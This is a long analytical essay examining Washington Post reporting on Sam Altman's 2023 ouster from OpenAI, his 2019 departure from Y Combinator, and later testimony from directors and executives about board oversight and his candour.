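# Elizabeth Dwoskin's Reporting on Sam Altman's November 2023 Ouster from OpenAI

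## The firing, the return and The Washington Post's articles

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He got the job back within five days. The directors who removed him gave almost no reasons in public, so employees, investors and journalists spent most of that week guessing why they had done it.

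The Washington Post published a detailed attempt to explain the firing on 22 November, hours after Altman won his return. In *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, Elizabeth Dwoskin and Nitasha Tiku (2023) reported that Altman's mentor had once made him leave Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator he ran before he turned to OpenAI full time. An incubator gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. Dwoskin and Tiku also reported that OpenAI's board fired Altman because he was trying to avoid checks on his power. By that account, the usual explanation, a quarrel between safety and commerce, missed the root cause.

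### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Large AI models soon cost more to build than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped what those investors could earn and kept the subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. By 2023 the board controlled the nonprofit, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, and that company controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business in which Microsoft held its stake. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company.

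The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits humanity, and had no comparable duty to investors. Nobody outside OpenAI's board could remove its members, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out a board that sacks a successful chief executive.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president and co-founder. The other four, referred to here as the old board, were Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a strategy director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. All of the old board except Sutskever were independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI. Three other directors had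 resigned earlier in the year: the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and the former congressman Will Hurd. Their departures cut the board from nine members to six, which made four votes a majority. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

### Five days in November

Altman joined a video meeting at noon on the Friday with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired, according to an account Brockman posted on X that night and Fortune (2023) reported. Sutskever then told Brockman in a separate call that he had lost his board seat. The company announced that Brockman would stay on as president. Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

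The board wrote in its public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, noted that afternoon that the announcement gave no details of the alleged lack of candour. The directors did not name any occasion when Altman had misled them. The charge concerns only oversight, meaning the board's ability to get true information from the chief executive and to overrule or dismiss him.

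The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She had joined OpenAI in 2018 and led the development of ChatGPT, and she spent her two days in the post trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday 19 November, while Altman was at the company's headquarters negotiating his return, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly turned down offers from the board. Shear had been in the first group of founders that Y Combinator backed, in 2005. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the week published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

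Late that Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go if they quit. On Monday, the staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. About 745 of the 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

The letter shows how little support the old board had inside the company, but it is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct. Most signatories could not see how he dealt with the directors, and many had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the ouster had put that sale in doubt.

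Late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco (early Wednesday on the east coast), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would also join. Fortune reported that D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into the affair, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out. Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased" by the agreement.

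OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November. Microsoft joined the board as a non-voting observer, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, and Murati became chief technology officer again. Sutskever left the board, and Altman wrote that the company was still discussing how Sutskever could continue working there.

### Dwoskin and the Post's coverage

According to Bioneers, a nonprofit media organisation, Dwoskin has covered Silicon Valley for the Post since 2016 and previously reported on big data and artificial intelligence for The Wall Street Journal. The editors who hired her wrote in a staff notice, reprinted by Talking Biz News, that she would cover the technology industry's companies, people and ideas. Prowly's *Elizabeth Dwoskin*, an undated media database entry, lists her as the Post's Silicon Valley correspondent, with articles on Elon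 Musk's cost-cutting drive in the federal government, on the software company Palantir and on the technology billionaires around Donald Trump.

Her co-author, Tiku, covered the culture of the same industry. Tiku joined the Post in 2019 and lost her job there in the layoffs of 4 February 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*).

The 22 November article was the second of three that the Post ran on the reasons for the ouster. Gerrit De Vynck, Tiku and Pranshu Verma wrote the first, on Saturday 18 November, when investors were already trying to get Altman reinstated. Tiku alone wrote the third, on 8 December, about warnings that the board had received from senior people at OpenAI. Only the second carries Dwoskin's name, and Tiku was the only reporter who worked on all three.

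### On whose word

Most of the new information in the 22 November article came from anonymous sources. Some claims have much stronger support than others.

| What Dwoskin and Tiku reported | Their stated sources |
|---|---|
| Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, flew to San Francisco to make Altman leave | Three people familiar with the incident |
| Altman put personal priorities first and was often absent from Y Combinator | Two of those three, and one further person |
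| OpenAI was the largest of those priorities | One person |
| Altman invested in start-ups he had found through Y Combinator, using a fund he created with his brother Jack | No source for the fact; one unnamed person for a hostile comment on his management |
| The board voted as it did because Altman was trying to avoid checks on his power | One person familiar with the board's proceedings |
| Altman refused to talk to possible directors whom he did not already know | The same person; one person familiar with Altman's thinking gave a different account |
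| Altman struck people as too opportunistic and alienated close allies | Six people familiar with his time in the technology world |
| Altman manipulated colleagues and sowed division among them | One person who had worked closely with him |
| Altman lied to an employee | Geoffrey Irving, by name, in a public post |
| Altman has rare gifts as a strategist, negotiator and judge of talent | Keith Rabois, by name |
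| Altman inspires exceptional loyalty | Ron Conway, by name |

Adding up the right-hand column could count some people more than once, because Dwoskin and Tiku did not specify whether the six people who described alienated allies included any of the four who discussed Y Combinator. There could be as few as six unnamed sources or more than a dozen. The phrase "familiar with" is also vague, since it could describe someone who was in the room or someone who heard about the meeting a week later.

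The claim about the board's motive matters most and has the least support. It came from one person, who also supplied most of the account of the talks over Altman's return and told the reporters that no single event had set off the firing and that the independent directors stood by their decision. This is good evidence that somebody close to the board was explaining the ouster in these terms by 22 November, but much weaker evidence of what four people had in mind when they voted. Directors can vote the same way for different reasons, and Sutskever had already changed his mind in public. The account also presents the independent directors rather favorably, as patient people looking for someone who could stand up to Altman, and readers who do not know who the source is cannot tell how far loyalty to the directors shaped it.

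Dwoskin and Tiku cited Altman's unwillingness to accept any board that was not heavily tilted in his favour as evidence that he wanted to avoid checks, but they did not specify when he had shown it. It could have been a reason for Friday's vote if he had been resisting new directors for months. If he showed it only in the weekend talks that followed, it cannot have been a reason for the vote, though it might have confirmed what the directors already believed.

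The reporters relied on one unnamed person on each side for their account of the talks. The person familiar with Altman's thinking said Altman had been willing to meet everyone on the board's shortlist except one candidate, whom he declined to meet on ethical grounds. The article offers no other evidence to help readers choose between the two versions. Dwoskin and Tiku wrote that the full reasoning for the firing was "still unclear", and the headline used the similarly cautious word "hints".

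The six people who described alienated allies are better placed to support the claim they were cited for, which was about how Altman was perceived. If six people who knew his career found him too opportunistic even by Silicon Valley's standards, he had that reputation with at least some of those around him. Their accounts don't establish whether he deserved it. They also don't show how many others shared the view, since reporters looking into a firing will naturally seek out people with complaints.

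Irving is the only critic the article names. A machine-learning researcher, he had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years and had since moved to Google DeepMind, a competitor. On Monday 20 November, as OpenAI's staff were backing Altman, he posted on X that he was disinclined to do the same. He wrote that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions" and had been "deceptive, manipulative, and worse to others", including close friends of Irving's. Because he signed the post, readers can weigh his direct experience against his job at a rival. They cannot check the alleged lies, because he described none of them in the passage the Post quoted and did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. His post lends some support to the unnamed colleague who described manipulation, but it has no bearing on what Altman told the board in 2023.

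The Post gave Altman's admirers a good deal of space. Dwoskin and Tiku themselves called him "an unparalleled fundraiser, a consummate negotiator", and they counted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Brian Chesky of Airbnb among his champions. People who knew him said he picked out unknown founders, mentored them and made introductions that changed their careers. Sutskever was one of those he had helped, which made the firing more personal.

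Rabois, a general partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, told the reporters that Altman was one of only three people he consulted before taking that job. He ranked Altman among the five best people in Silicon Valley at spotting talent. He also recalled that Altman, as a Stanford dropout, had persuaded a major telecommunications company to do business with Loopt, his first start-up, and saw the same quality in the Microsoft deal. Rabois thought people found Altman polarising because they envied him. Conway, a venture capitalist, blamed "a rogue board of directors" and pointed to the staff letter: "I've never seen this kind of loyalty anywhere."

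Conway and Rabois were both friends of Altman's. Conway had known him since about 2005, and Altman had officiated at Rabois's wedding. In the remarks the Post printed, both men spoke about Altman's talent and following, but neither claimed to know what had happened between him and the directors. Their remarks therefore don't show whether he misled the board.

Irving was the only critic of Altman named in the article, while Rabois and Conway praised Altman on the record. The other critics may have stayed anonymous because Altman had just won and had influence over careers and investments across the industry, whereas praising him that week was safe. But unnamed critics also face no consequences if they exaggerate.

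A few passages have no stated source. Dwoskin and Tiku wrote that a "growing group" accused Altman of using his influence to stifle smaller open-source competitors (companies that release their models for anyone to use), and that executives and investors had come to see his dealings with regulators as a danger to the field. They gave no names or numbers for either group. They also described the new board as "composed of allies", which is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo's seat on it, since he had voted to fire Altman five days earlier. Later in the article, they reported that the old board was optimistic about Taylor and Summers.

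The Y Combinator story is the best supported of the article's main claims. Three people confirmed the event, which no one had reported before, and an event is easier to confirm than a motive. Graham did not respond to a request for comment. Dwoskin and Tiku themselves connected the episode to OpenAI, writing that Graham's worries "would be echoed by OpenAI's board". They cited no one saying the directors had Y Combinator in mind when they voted, so the article could be right about one episode and wrong about the other.

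## How Altman left Y Combinator

Dwoskin and Tiku dated Altman's departure to 2019, when he had been president of Y Combinator for five years. By their account, Graham, who had surprised the industry by choosing Altman for the job, flew from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to remove him because he worried that Altman put his own interests ahead of the organisation's. Their sources also said that Altman's frequent absences annoyed his colleagues and some of the start-ups he was supposed to help. Nobody in this part of the article accused him of lying, an accusation that became part of the public argument about Y Combinator only in 2026.

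The reporters wrote that Altman's investments in Y Combinator start-ups, through a fund he created with his brother, had nothing to do with his removal. They called the investments "a kind of double-dipping", but added that other founders did the same and that Y Combinator later limited the practice.

### "The boot" or "asked to leave"

The article's wording matters because much of the later dispute was about the word "fired". The first sentence described Altman as having been "on the outs" before, the second described Graham flying in to give him "the boot", and a few paragraphs later the article referred to "his initial firing". The main headline mentioned only the firing at OpenAI. The Post's subheading was milder than the text, describing Altman as "asked to leave by his mentor". Gulf News, which reprinted the article, replaced that subheading with one about "allegations of self-interest".

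"Initial firing" is also ambiguous. Near the end of the article, the phrase refers to OpenAI's dismissal of Altman the previous Friday. In the passage on Y Combinator it most naturally refers to 2019, but if it means OpenAI there too, the reporters never called Altman's exit from Y Combinator a firing. Other outlets did call it one. In *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, Al-Sibai wrote on the technology site Futurism that Y Combinator had fired Altman and that Graham "did the sacking".

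### What was new

Earlier reports had said only that Altman "stepped down", as Al-Sibai noted, so the Post was the first to report that he had been pushed out. A month later, on 24 December 2023, the Wall Street Journal profile *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* reported that Y Combinator's leaders had asked him to resign after partners alleged that he put personal projects, including OpenAI, ahead of his duties as president.

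The Journal's reporters also described those projects. Altman had created a nonprofit called YC Research, which housed OpenAI and other ventures of his own, and he ran it without the firm's longtime partners. By early 2018 he was rarely at Y Combinator's headquarters in Mountain View and spent more of his time at OpenAI, then a small research group. The partners began to lose faith in his leadership. For years afterwards, even Peter Thiel, who had backed Altman's own investment firm, did not know why Altman had left.

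That firm, Hydrazine, is apparently the fund the Post had in mind. Altman launched it in 2012 and kept it while he was president, but he barred other partners from running their own funds, which caused tension. The Post says Y Combinator later limited such investing, but this reflects less well on Altman if he was limiting other people. The ban also gave some partners a grievance against him, which may colour what unnamed partners say about his character.

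The Journal's account conflicts with the Post's on Graham's role. The Post described him flying from Britain to dismiss his protégé, but Graham, who had not answered Dwoskin and Tiku, told the Journal, "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me." Jessica Livingston, his wife and co-founder, said he was correct. The Journal did not mention a flight. Graham may well have made the trip, but the Post probably overstated his part in the dismissal.

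### Did the founders tell him to go?

Graham also told the Journal that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired' because he agreed immediately". This is a weak argument, because people who resign on request usually agree to it, and how quickly they agree is little evidence of whose idea it was.

Graham gave a better reason in an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. He told them that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, an essay on the technology blog Daring Fireball, reproduces the passage. If Graham is right, "fired" is the wrong word, though the two founders could still have pressed Altman to leave.

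Farrow and Marantz reported that Graham and Livingston had a frank conversation with Altman, and that Graham afterwards told people Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Altman told the reporters that he did not resist. He has maintained, in public and under oath in recent depositions, that Y Combinator never fired him.

The best evidence of resistance concerns the title of chairman. Jyotis (2019), in *Sam Altman Will Be No Longer The President Of Y Combinator*, reported that the firm's blog announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman would give up the presidency and serve as chairman. According to *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, Altman had proposed this to smooth his exit and published the news pre-emptively, although the partnership had never agreed to it. Farrow and Marantz reported that in May a post announcing the new president carried a note that Altman was "transitioning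 to Chairman". A few months later the note was changed to say he had "stepped away from any formal position", and the sentence was later removed. In 2021 a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, still listed him as chairman. Altman said he learned of the listing much later.

The dates make it less likely that Altman simply claimed the title for himself. If he announced the chairmanship in March without permission, Y Combinator had two months to correct it, but its own post in May repeated the claim. Perhaps the partners let the claim stand for a while to avoid embarrassment, or perhaps they had not agreed among themselves. The deletion does show that he ended up with less than he had announced.

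The jury trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, *Musk v. Altman*, did little to settle any of this. Altman testified in Oakland on 12 May 2026, and when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to bring up the New Yorker profile, the judge quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported. In The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account, Altman answered questions about his honesty in general terms: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

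The Post, the Journal, the New Yorker and Graham all agree that the founders started the conversation that ended Altman's presidency. Altman has denied that he was fired and that he resisted, but neither denial contradicts this. The Post's subheading was accurate, but "the boot" and "firing" were stronger than the evidence now supports.

### Staying by giving up OpenAI

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman from OpenAI, next raised the matter publicly in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired* quoted. She gave his record as one reason the pressure to reinstate him had been so strong, saying that Y Combinator had fired him and that this was "hushed up at the time".

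Graham replied on X within days, in a statement that Daring Fireball reprinted in full. He wrote that Altman had run both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told him that if he meant to work there full time, Y Combinator should find somebody else, and Altman agreed. Graham wrote that the founders did not want Altman to leave, only "to choose one or the other", and would also have accepted his handing OpenAI to another chief executive.

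TechCrunch's *Paul Graham claims Sam Altman wasn't fired from Y Combinator* (30 May 2024) pointed out that Graham's claim contradicted earlier reports of a forced resignation. It also noted that he posted around the time that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, by then OpenAI directors, published an op-ed. The timing isn't evidence that they coordinated, because Toner's interview had put the subject back in the news and Graham had his own reason to respond.

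His chronology has a problem, though. OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary on 11 March 2019, three days after Y Combinator's blog had said that Altman was giving up the presidency, so the announcement can't have prompted Livingston's ultimatum. Graham may have meant that he and Livingston heard about the plan privately. Altman testified in 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice, that OpenAI's board approved the subsidiary after Musk left the board in February 2018, so there was time for them to hear of it. If so, Graham's statement is loosely worded but could still be true.

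A larger problem is that only Graham has described the offer in detail. Livingston backed him in December 2023, but she endorsed his remark about who "fired" Altman and how quickly Altman agreed. The comments the Journal printed don't mention a choice between jobs. But none of the unnamed people the Post and the Journal cited is reported as saying that Altman asked to keep Y Combinator and was refused. He probably could have stayed if he had given up OpenAI, though the offer may not have given him much of a choice. One of the Post's sources said that Altman saw OpenAI as his life's mission, and Graham and Livingston, who had known him since 2005, could guess which job he would pick.

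The offer's credibility also depends on what the partners were complaining about. Giving up OpenAI would have solved the problem if they objected to Altman's absence, but not if they thought he was dishonest, in which case the founders would have had little reason to let him stay.

### Distrust among the partners

Farrow and Marantz took the second view. They reported that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour that they complained to Graham. Whatever Graham said in public, they wrote, he made clear in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Farrow and Marantz themselves described the departure only as "not entirely mutual". They based their account on discussions with several Y Combinator founders and partners and on documents from the period.

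In posts on X the same week, collected by Daring Fireball, Graham denied that he and Livingston had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He wrote that he kept insisting on this because it was "so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions". He recalled that the remark about lying came from a conversation with a partner after Altman had resigned. The partner said that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had reported no discontent among them, which made him "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every president of Y Combinator says the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor was also mistaken about this.

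By Graham's explanation, the remark was a claim about a single subject, not a general charge, and he had raised it only as one of two possibilities. This is believable, because people do repeat a sentence years later without the half that softened it. But in giving this explanation, Graham also conceded that partners had been unhappy and that Altman had assured the founders of the opposite.

The two accounts differ on when Graham learned of the unhappiness. Graham says he learned of it after the resignation, in which case it can't have been his reason for seeking one. The New Yorker reports that partners had complained to him by 2018, before the frank conversation with Altman. Both accounts can be right only if the earlier complaints were about something else, such as absence, and Graham did not count them as general unhappiness. A dated email from a partner to Graham could settle the question.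 Farrow and Marantz may have had one, but the passage does not describe their documents.

Graham has reasons to protect Altman's reputation. Altman acknowledged at trial that he holds an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator's investment, as Tech Brew reported. Feedbagel's *Undisclosed Financial Stake* (2026), a summary of a critical article, says Graham and Y Combinator have an interest worth billions of dollars and faults the New Yorker for not disclosing it. Graham also chose Altman as Y Combinator's president, so a story about Altman's dishonesty reflects on Graham's judgement. These interests make it easier to imagine that Graham was blunter in private than in public, but they do not show that he was.

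Graham has also said little in support of Altman's character. The *Daring Fireball* essay notes that Graham's posts rebutted the word "removed" but never called Altman honest or trustworthy. Later in April, as the trial opened, Graham wrote that Altman was "not qualitatively different from other powerful people in SV" (Silicon Valley), according to The Ringer (2026), but he did not vouch for those people's honesty either.

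The Post, the Journal and the New Yorker all relied on unnamed people close to Y Combinator, and only a few people can have known what the founders said to Altman. The same three or four could have spoken to all three publications, so the number of reports matters less than it might seem to. The New Yorker's documents are the only clear addition to those sources.

Complaints about Altman's absence and divided attention are the best supported. They appear in the Post and the Journal, and they fit Graham's own account that Altman had two jobs. The evidence that the founders acted because partners thought Altman was dishonest is weaker. It comes from the New Yorker, and the person best placed to know denies it. Distrust may have been part of the reason, but nobody has yet published proof.

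### What OpenAI's directors had heard

Later testimony shows that OpenAI's directors had at least heard a version of the story, though Dwoskin and Tiku did not show that the directors knew of Graham's worries. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever answered questions about a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he had sent to the three independent directors before the firing. It included the sentence "Sam was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors" and listed those behaviours as creating chaos, starting many new projects and setting people against each other.

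Sutskever heard this from Mira Murati, and the memo traced it to a conversation between Murati and another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever testified that he did not try to verify the claim with Lightcap. The claim therefore reached the directors through several people, and the reasons it gave only partly match the Post's. The many new projects fit, but Dwoskin and Tiku's sources on Y Combinator did not mention Altman turning people against each other there.

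The memo shows that the story was circulating at OpenAI before any newspaper printed it, though it doesn't help establish what happened in 2019. A person "familiar with the incident" in November 2023 may therefore not have learned of it at Y Combinator. Toner, one of the memo's three recipients, had read the claim before the Post published it. But when she told the podcast audience that Altman had lost his earlier job, she cited "some of the reporting," so her statement isn't independent confirmation.

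## The claim that Altman avoided the board's oversight

Dwoskin and Tiku based their explanation of the vote on a single source, who was unnamed. According to that explanation, the directors feared Altman was avoiding checks on his power, and no single event had set off the firing. Three of the four directors have since testified under oath, so readers no longer need an unnamed source to learn what the directors believed. It is harder to determine whether they were right, because the claim concerns Altman's intentions as well as his conduct.

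### The talks over a new board

The article's main example was Altman's behaviour in the weekend after he was fired. In the Gulf News reprint, the person close to the board said that all four directors were ready to reinstate Altman and give up their own seats, provided he accepted successors who would supervise him properly. They met and approved of one candidate Altman had recommended. According to this person, it was clear by Sunday that Altman wanted a board majority that would let him get his way.

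The article's two sources on the talks disagreed about whether Altman refused to meet anyone he didn't know or only one person on the directors' shortlist. Both accounts can be true only if he already knew everyone else on the list or changed his mind over the weekend. Neither source named the candidates, so outsiders can't check.

The final agreement is better evidence. The directors had narrowed their demands to three: no board seat for Altman, an investigation, and at least one existing director staying on. Altman accepted all three, although the staff's threat to leave had put him in a strong position. If he had been unwilling to accept any oversight, he would probably have held out for more.

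At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that he would return only if the old board left and a "stable" new one that "would work with me" replaced it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. So he bargained over who would supervise him. But few executives would agree to work under directors who had just fired them, and "work with me" could mean cooperative directors as easily as compliant ones.

Dwoskin and Tiku also wrote that founders commonly fill boards with allies, and called the practice "start-up gospel" from Peter Thiel, one of Altman's mentors. The practice mattered more at OpenAI, where only the board could dismiss Altman.

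These talks came after the vote, so if the Post's explanation is right, the directors must have had earlier reasons to worry about oversight.

### Complaints from senior staff

Tiku reported some of those reasons on 8 December, in an article that Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quoted at length. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told her that a small number of senior leaders, some of whom managed large teams, had gone to the directors that autumn. The leaders alleged that Altman had been psychologically abusive, had set employees against each other and had caused chaos and delays.

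Several employees also told the board that they feared retaliation. One said that Altman had become hostile after the employee gave him critical feedback, and had undermined the employee with their own team. The directors reviewed Altman's conduct and weighed the loyalty he had in parts of the company against the risk that key leaders would leave.

The complaints reminded the directors of their own dealings with Altman, though the directors did not mention abuse. They had already been debating whether they could hold him accountable. Several thought he had lied to them in a campaign to remove Toner from the board after she published a paper critical of OpenAI.

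This explanation differs somewhat from the one in the 22 November article. Tiku called the staff complaints "a major factor", and wrote that the directors' sense that they could not oversee Altman was at least part of the motive. In November, she and Dwoskin had reported that the vote was "rooted in" his avoidance of checks. The December version is more cautious and more convincing, since it describes things the directors had heard before they voted. It also had two sources instead of one, though one may have been the November source.

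Tiku also reported that people who identified themselves as OpenAI employees described intense peer pressure to sign the staff letter. Some wrote on Blind, an anonymous app that requires a work email address. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The pressure is another reason not to read the letter as a judgement on Altman's conduct. But the extracts do not include the number of employees who felt pressured, and McCauley's account of the calls was second-hand.

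### Toner's account

Toner explained her vote in the same May 2024 podcast interview in which she brought up Y Combinator. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. When directors raised a concern, she said, he always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and eventually the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them.

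Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, gave similar testimony in 2026. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis took no part in the firing, but she is hardly neutral, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her evidence and Toner's make it likely that the board wasn't told about the launch beforehand. They don't show that Altman withheld the information on purpose, since he could have failed to tell the board through carelessness.

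The campaign against Toner is better evidence of intent. In October 2023 she published a paper she had co-written that presented the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. If she had left and an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would probably have split three to three, with Altman, Brockman and the ally on one side and the remaining directors on the other, leaving no majority to dismiss him.

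Nobody has shown that Altman made this calculation, and Toner's article gave him another reason to want her gone. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. Sutskever had discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Wanting to remove Toner was therefore not in itself an attempt to escape oversight. The accusation depends on the alleged lies, which Toner did not spell out in the remarks that Hetzner quoted.

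### Sutskever's memos

Toner spoke after she had lost her seat, when she had good reason to defend her vote. Sutskever's memo on Altman does not have this weakness, because he wrote it before the firing. He testified in the deposition that he had already shared his concerns with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He wanted the directors to dismiss Altman, and he began the memo by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another.

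Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. So at least one director believed before the vote that Altman could stop the board from examining his conduct. That belief is closer to the Post's explanation than any passage of the memo that the lawyers read out.

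Accounts differ on the memo's length. The 52 pages that lawyers discussed in the deposition were about Altman. Farrow and Marantz described roughly 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman, drawn from sources such as Slack messages and personnel documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Sutskever testified that he also wrote a memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

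Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati, who Sutskever said had given him most or all of the screenshots. He did not speak to several of the colleagues he wrote about, even where he was reporting what they thought. He suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did have some firsthand knowledge, and said that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

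The passages read out in the deposition are mostly about how Altman treated his executives, so they support Tiku's December article more directly than the explanation she and Dwoskin published in November. One section, titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", resembles the complaint in Tiku's article about hostility after critical feedback. Both may describe the same episode, in which case the memo confirms that the complaint existed but does not add a second one.

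Sutskever's testimony also helps to explain the timing. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That fits the unnamed source's statement that there was no single catalyst. Sutskever was also not a neutral investigator, because he had favoured Altman's removal long before the directors asked him for evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he spent about a year collecting the material, but in the deposition he said that he had considered the idea for a year and that the directors asked him for screenshots only after he had talked to them.

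Sutskever's doubts about Altman went back to at least September 2017, when he and Brockman sent Altman a message during negotiations over OpenAI's structure. They wrote that they had not trusted his judgements during the process, and asked whether building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) was really his main motivation. Musk's lawyer showed the message at the trial. It doesn't concern the board's powers, and Brockman later became Altman's closest ally. But it is evidence that Sutskever didn't make up his distrust to justify the firing.

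### The directors under oath

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley in early May 2026. Toner said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the pattern concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". The legal newspaper Daily Journal quoted Toner as saying she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things".

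McCauley listed three "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of OpenAI's senior leaders. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. The Mendocino Voice also reported her saying that the board was hearing of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) gave the phrase as a "toxic culture of lying" in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

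Toner's words closely match what the unnamed source told the Post in 2023, including the point that there was no single cause. But the two accounts may not be independent. The source knew the board's proceedings, and so was either a director or someone who had probably learned the directors' reasons from them. Toner and McCauley may simply have repeated the same account in public. Their testimony does show that Dwoskin and Tiku reported the directors' reasons accurately and that at least two directors were prepared to give those reasons under oath, but it can't show that the directors had judged Altman correctly.

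The directors complained in their public statement of 17 November, before the talks over a new board began, that Altman was hindering their work. So they can't have invented the oversight explanation after those talks went badly.

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and confirmed the memo's main charges. He said he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason for wanting Altman back is consistent with his accusation that Altman lied. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. Although he runs a competing company, a stake that large gave him little financial reason to damage OpenAI's chief executive.

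### Murati's two positions

Murati is the most useful witness outside the board because she criticised Altman's conduct but still wanted him to keep his job. In testimony played on 6 May, she said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She said he had at times deceived her and others, had pitted executives against one another and had undermined her as technology chief. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported.

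She supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, so her testimony and the memo are not independent sources. She may also have been among the senior leaders in Tiku's December article. Fortune (2024) noted both a New York Times report that she had complained to the board about Altman's management and her denial. The denial could be accurate in a narrow sense if she took her complaints to Sutskever and he took them to the directors. Her testimony adds direct experience, which Sutskever often lacked.

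It is less clear what she wanted before the vote. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Perhaps she listened without agreeing, or changed her mind when she saw what the firing was doing to the company.

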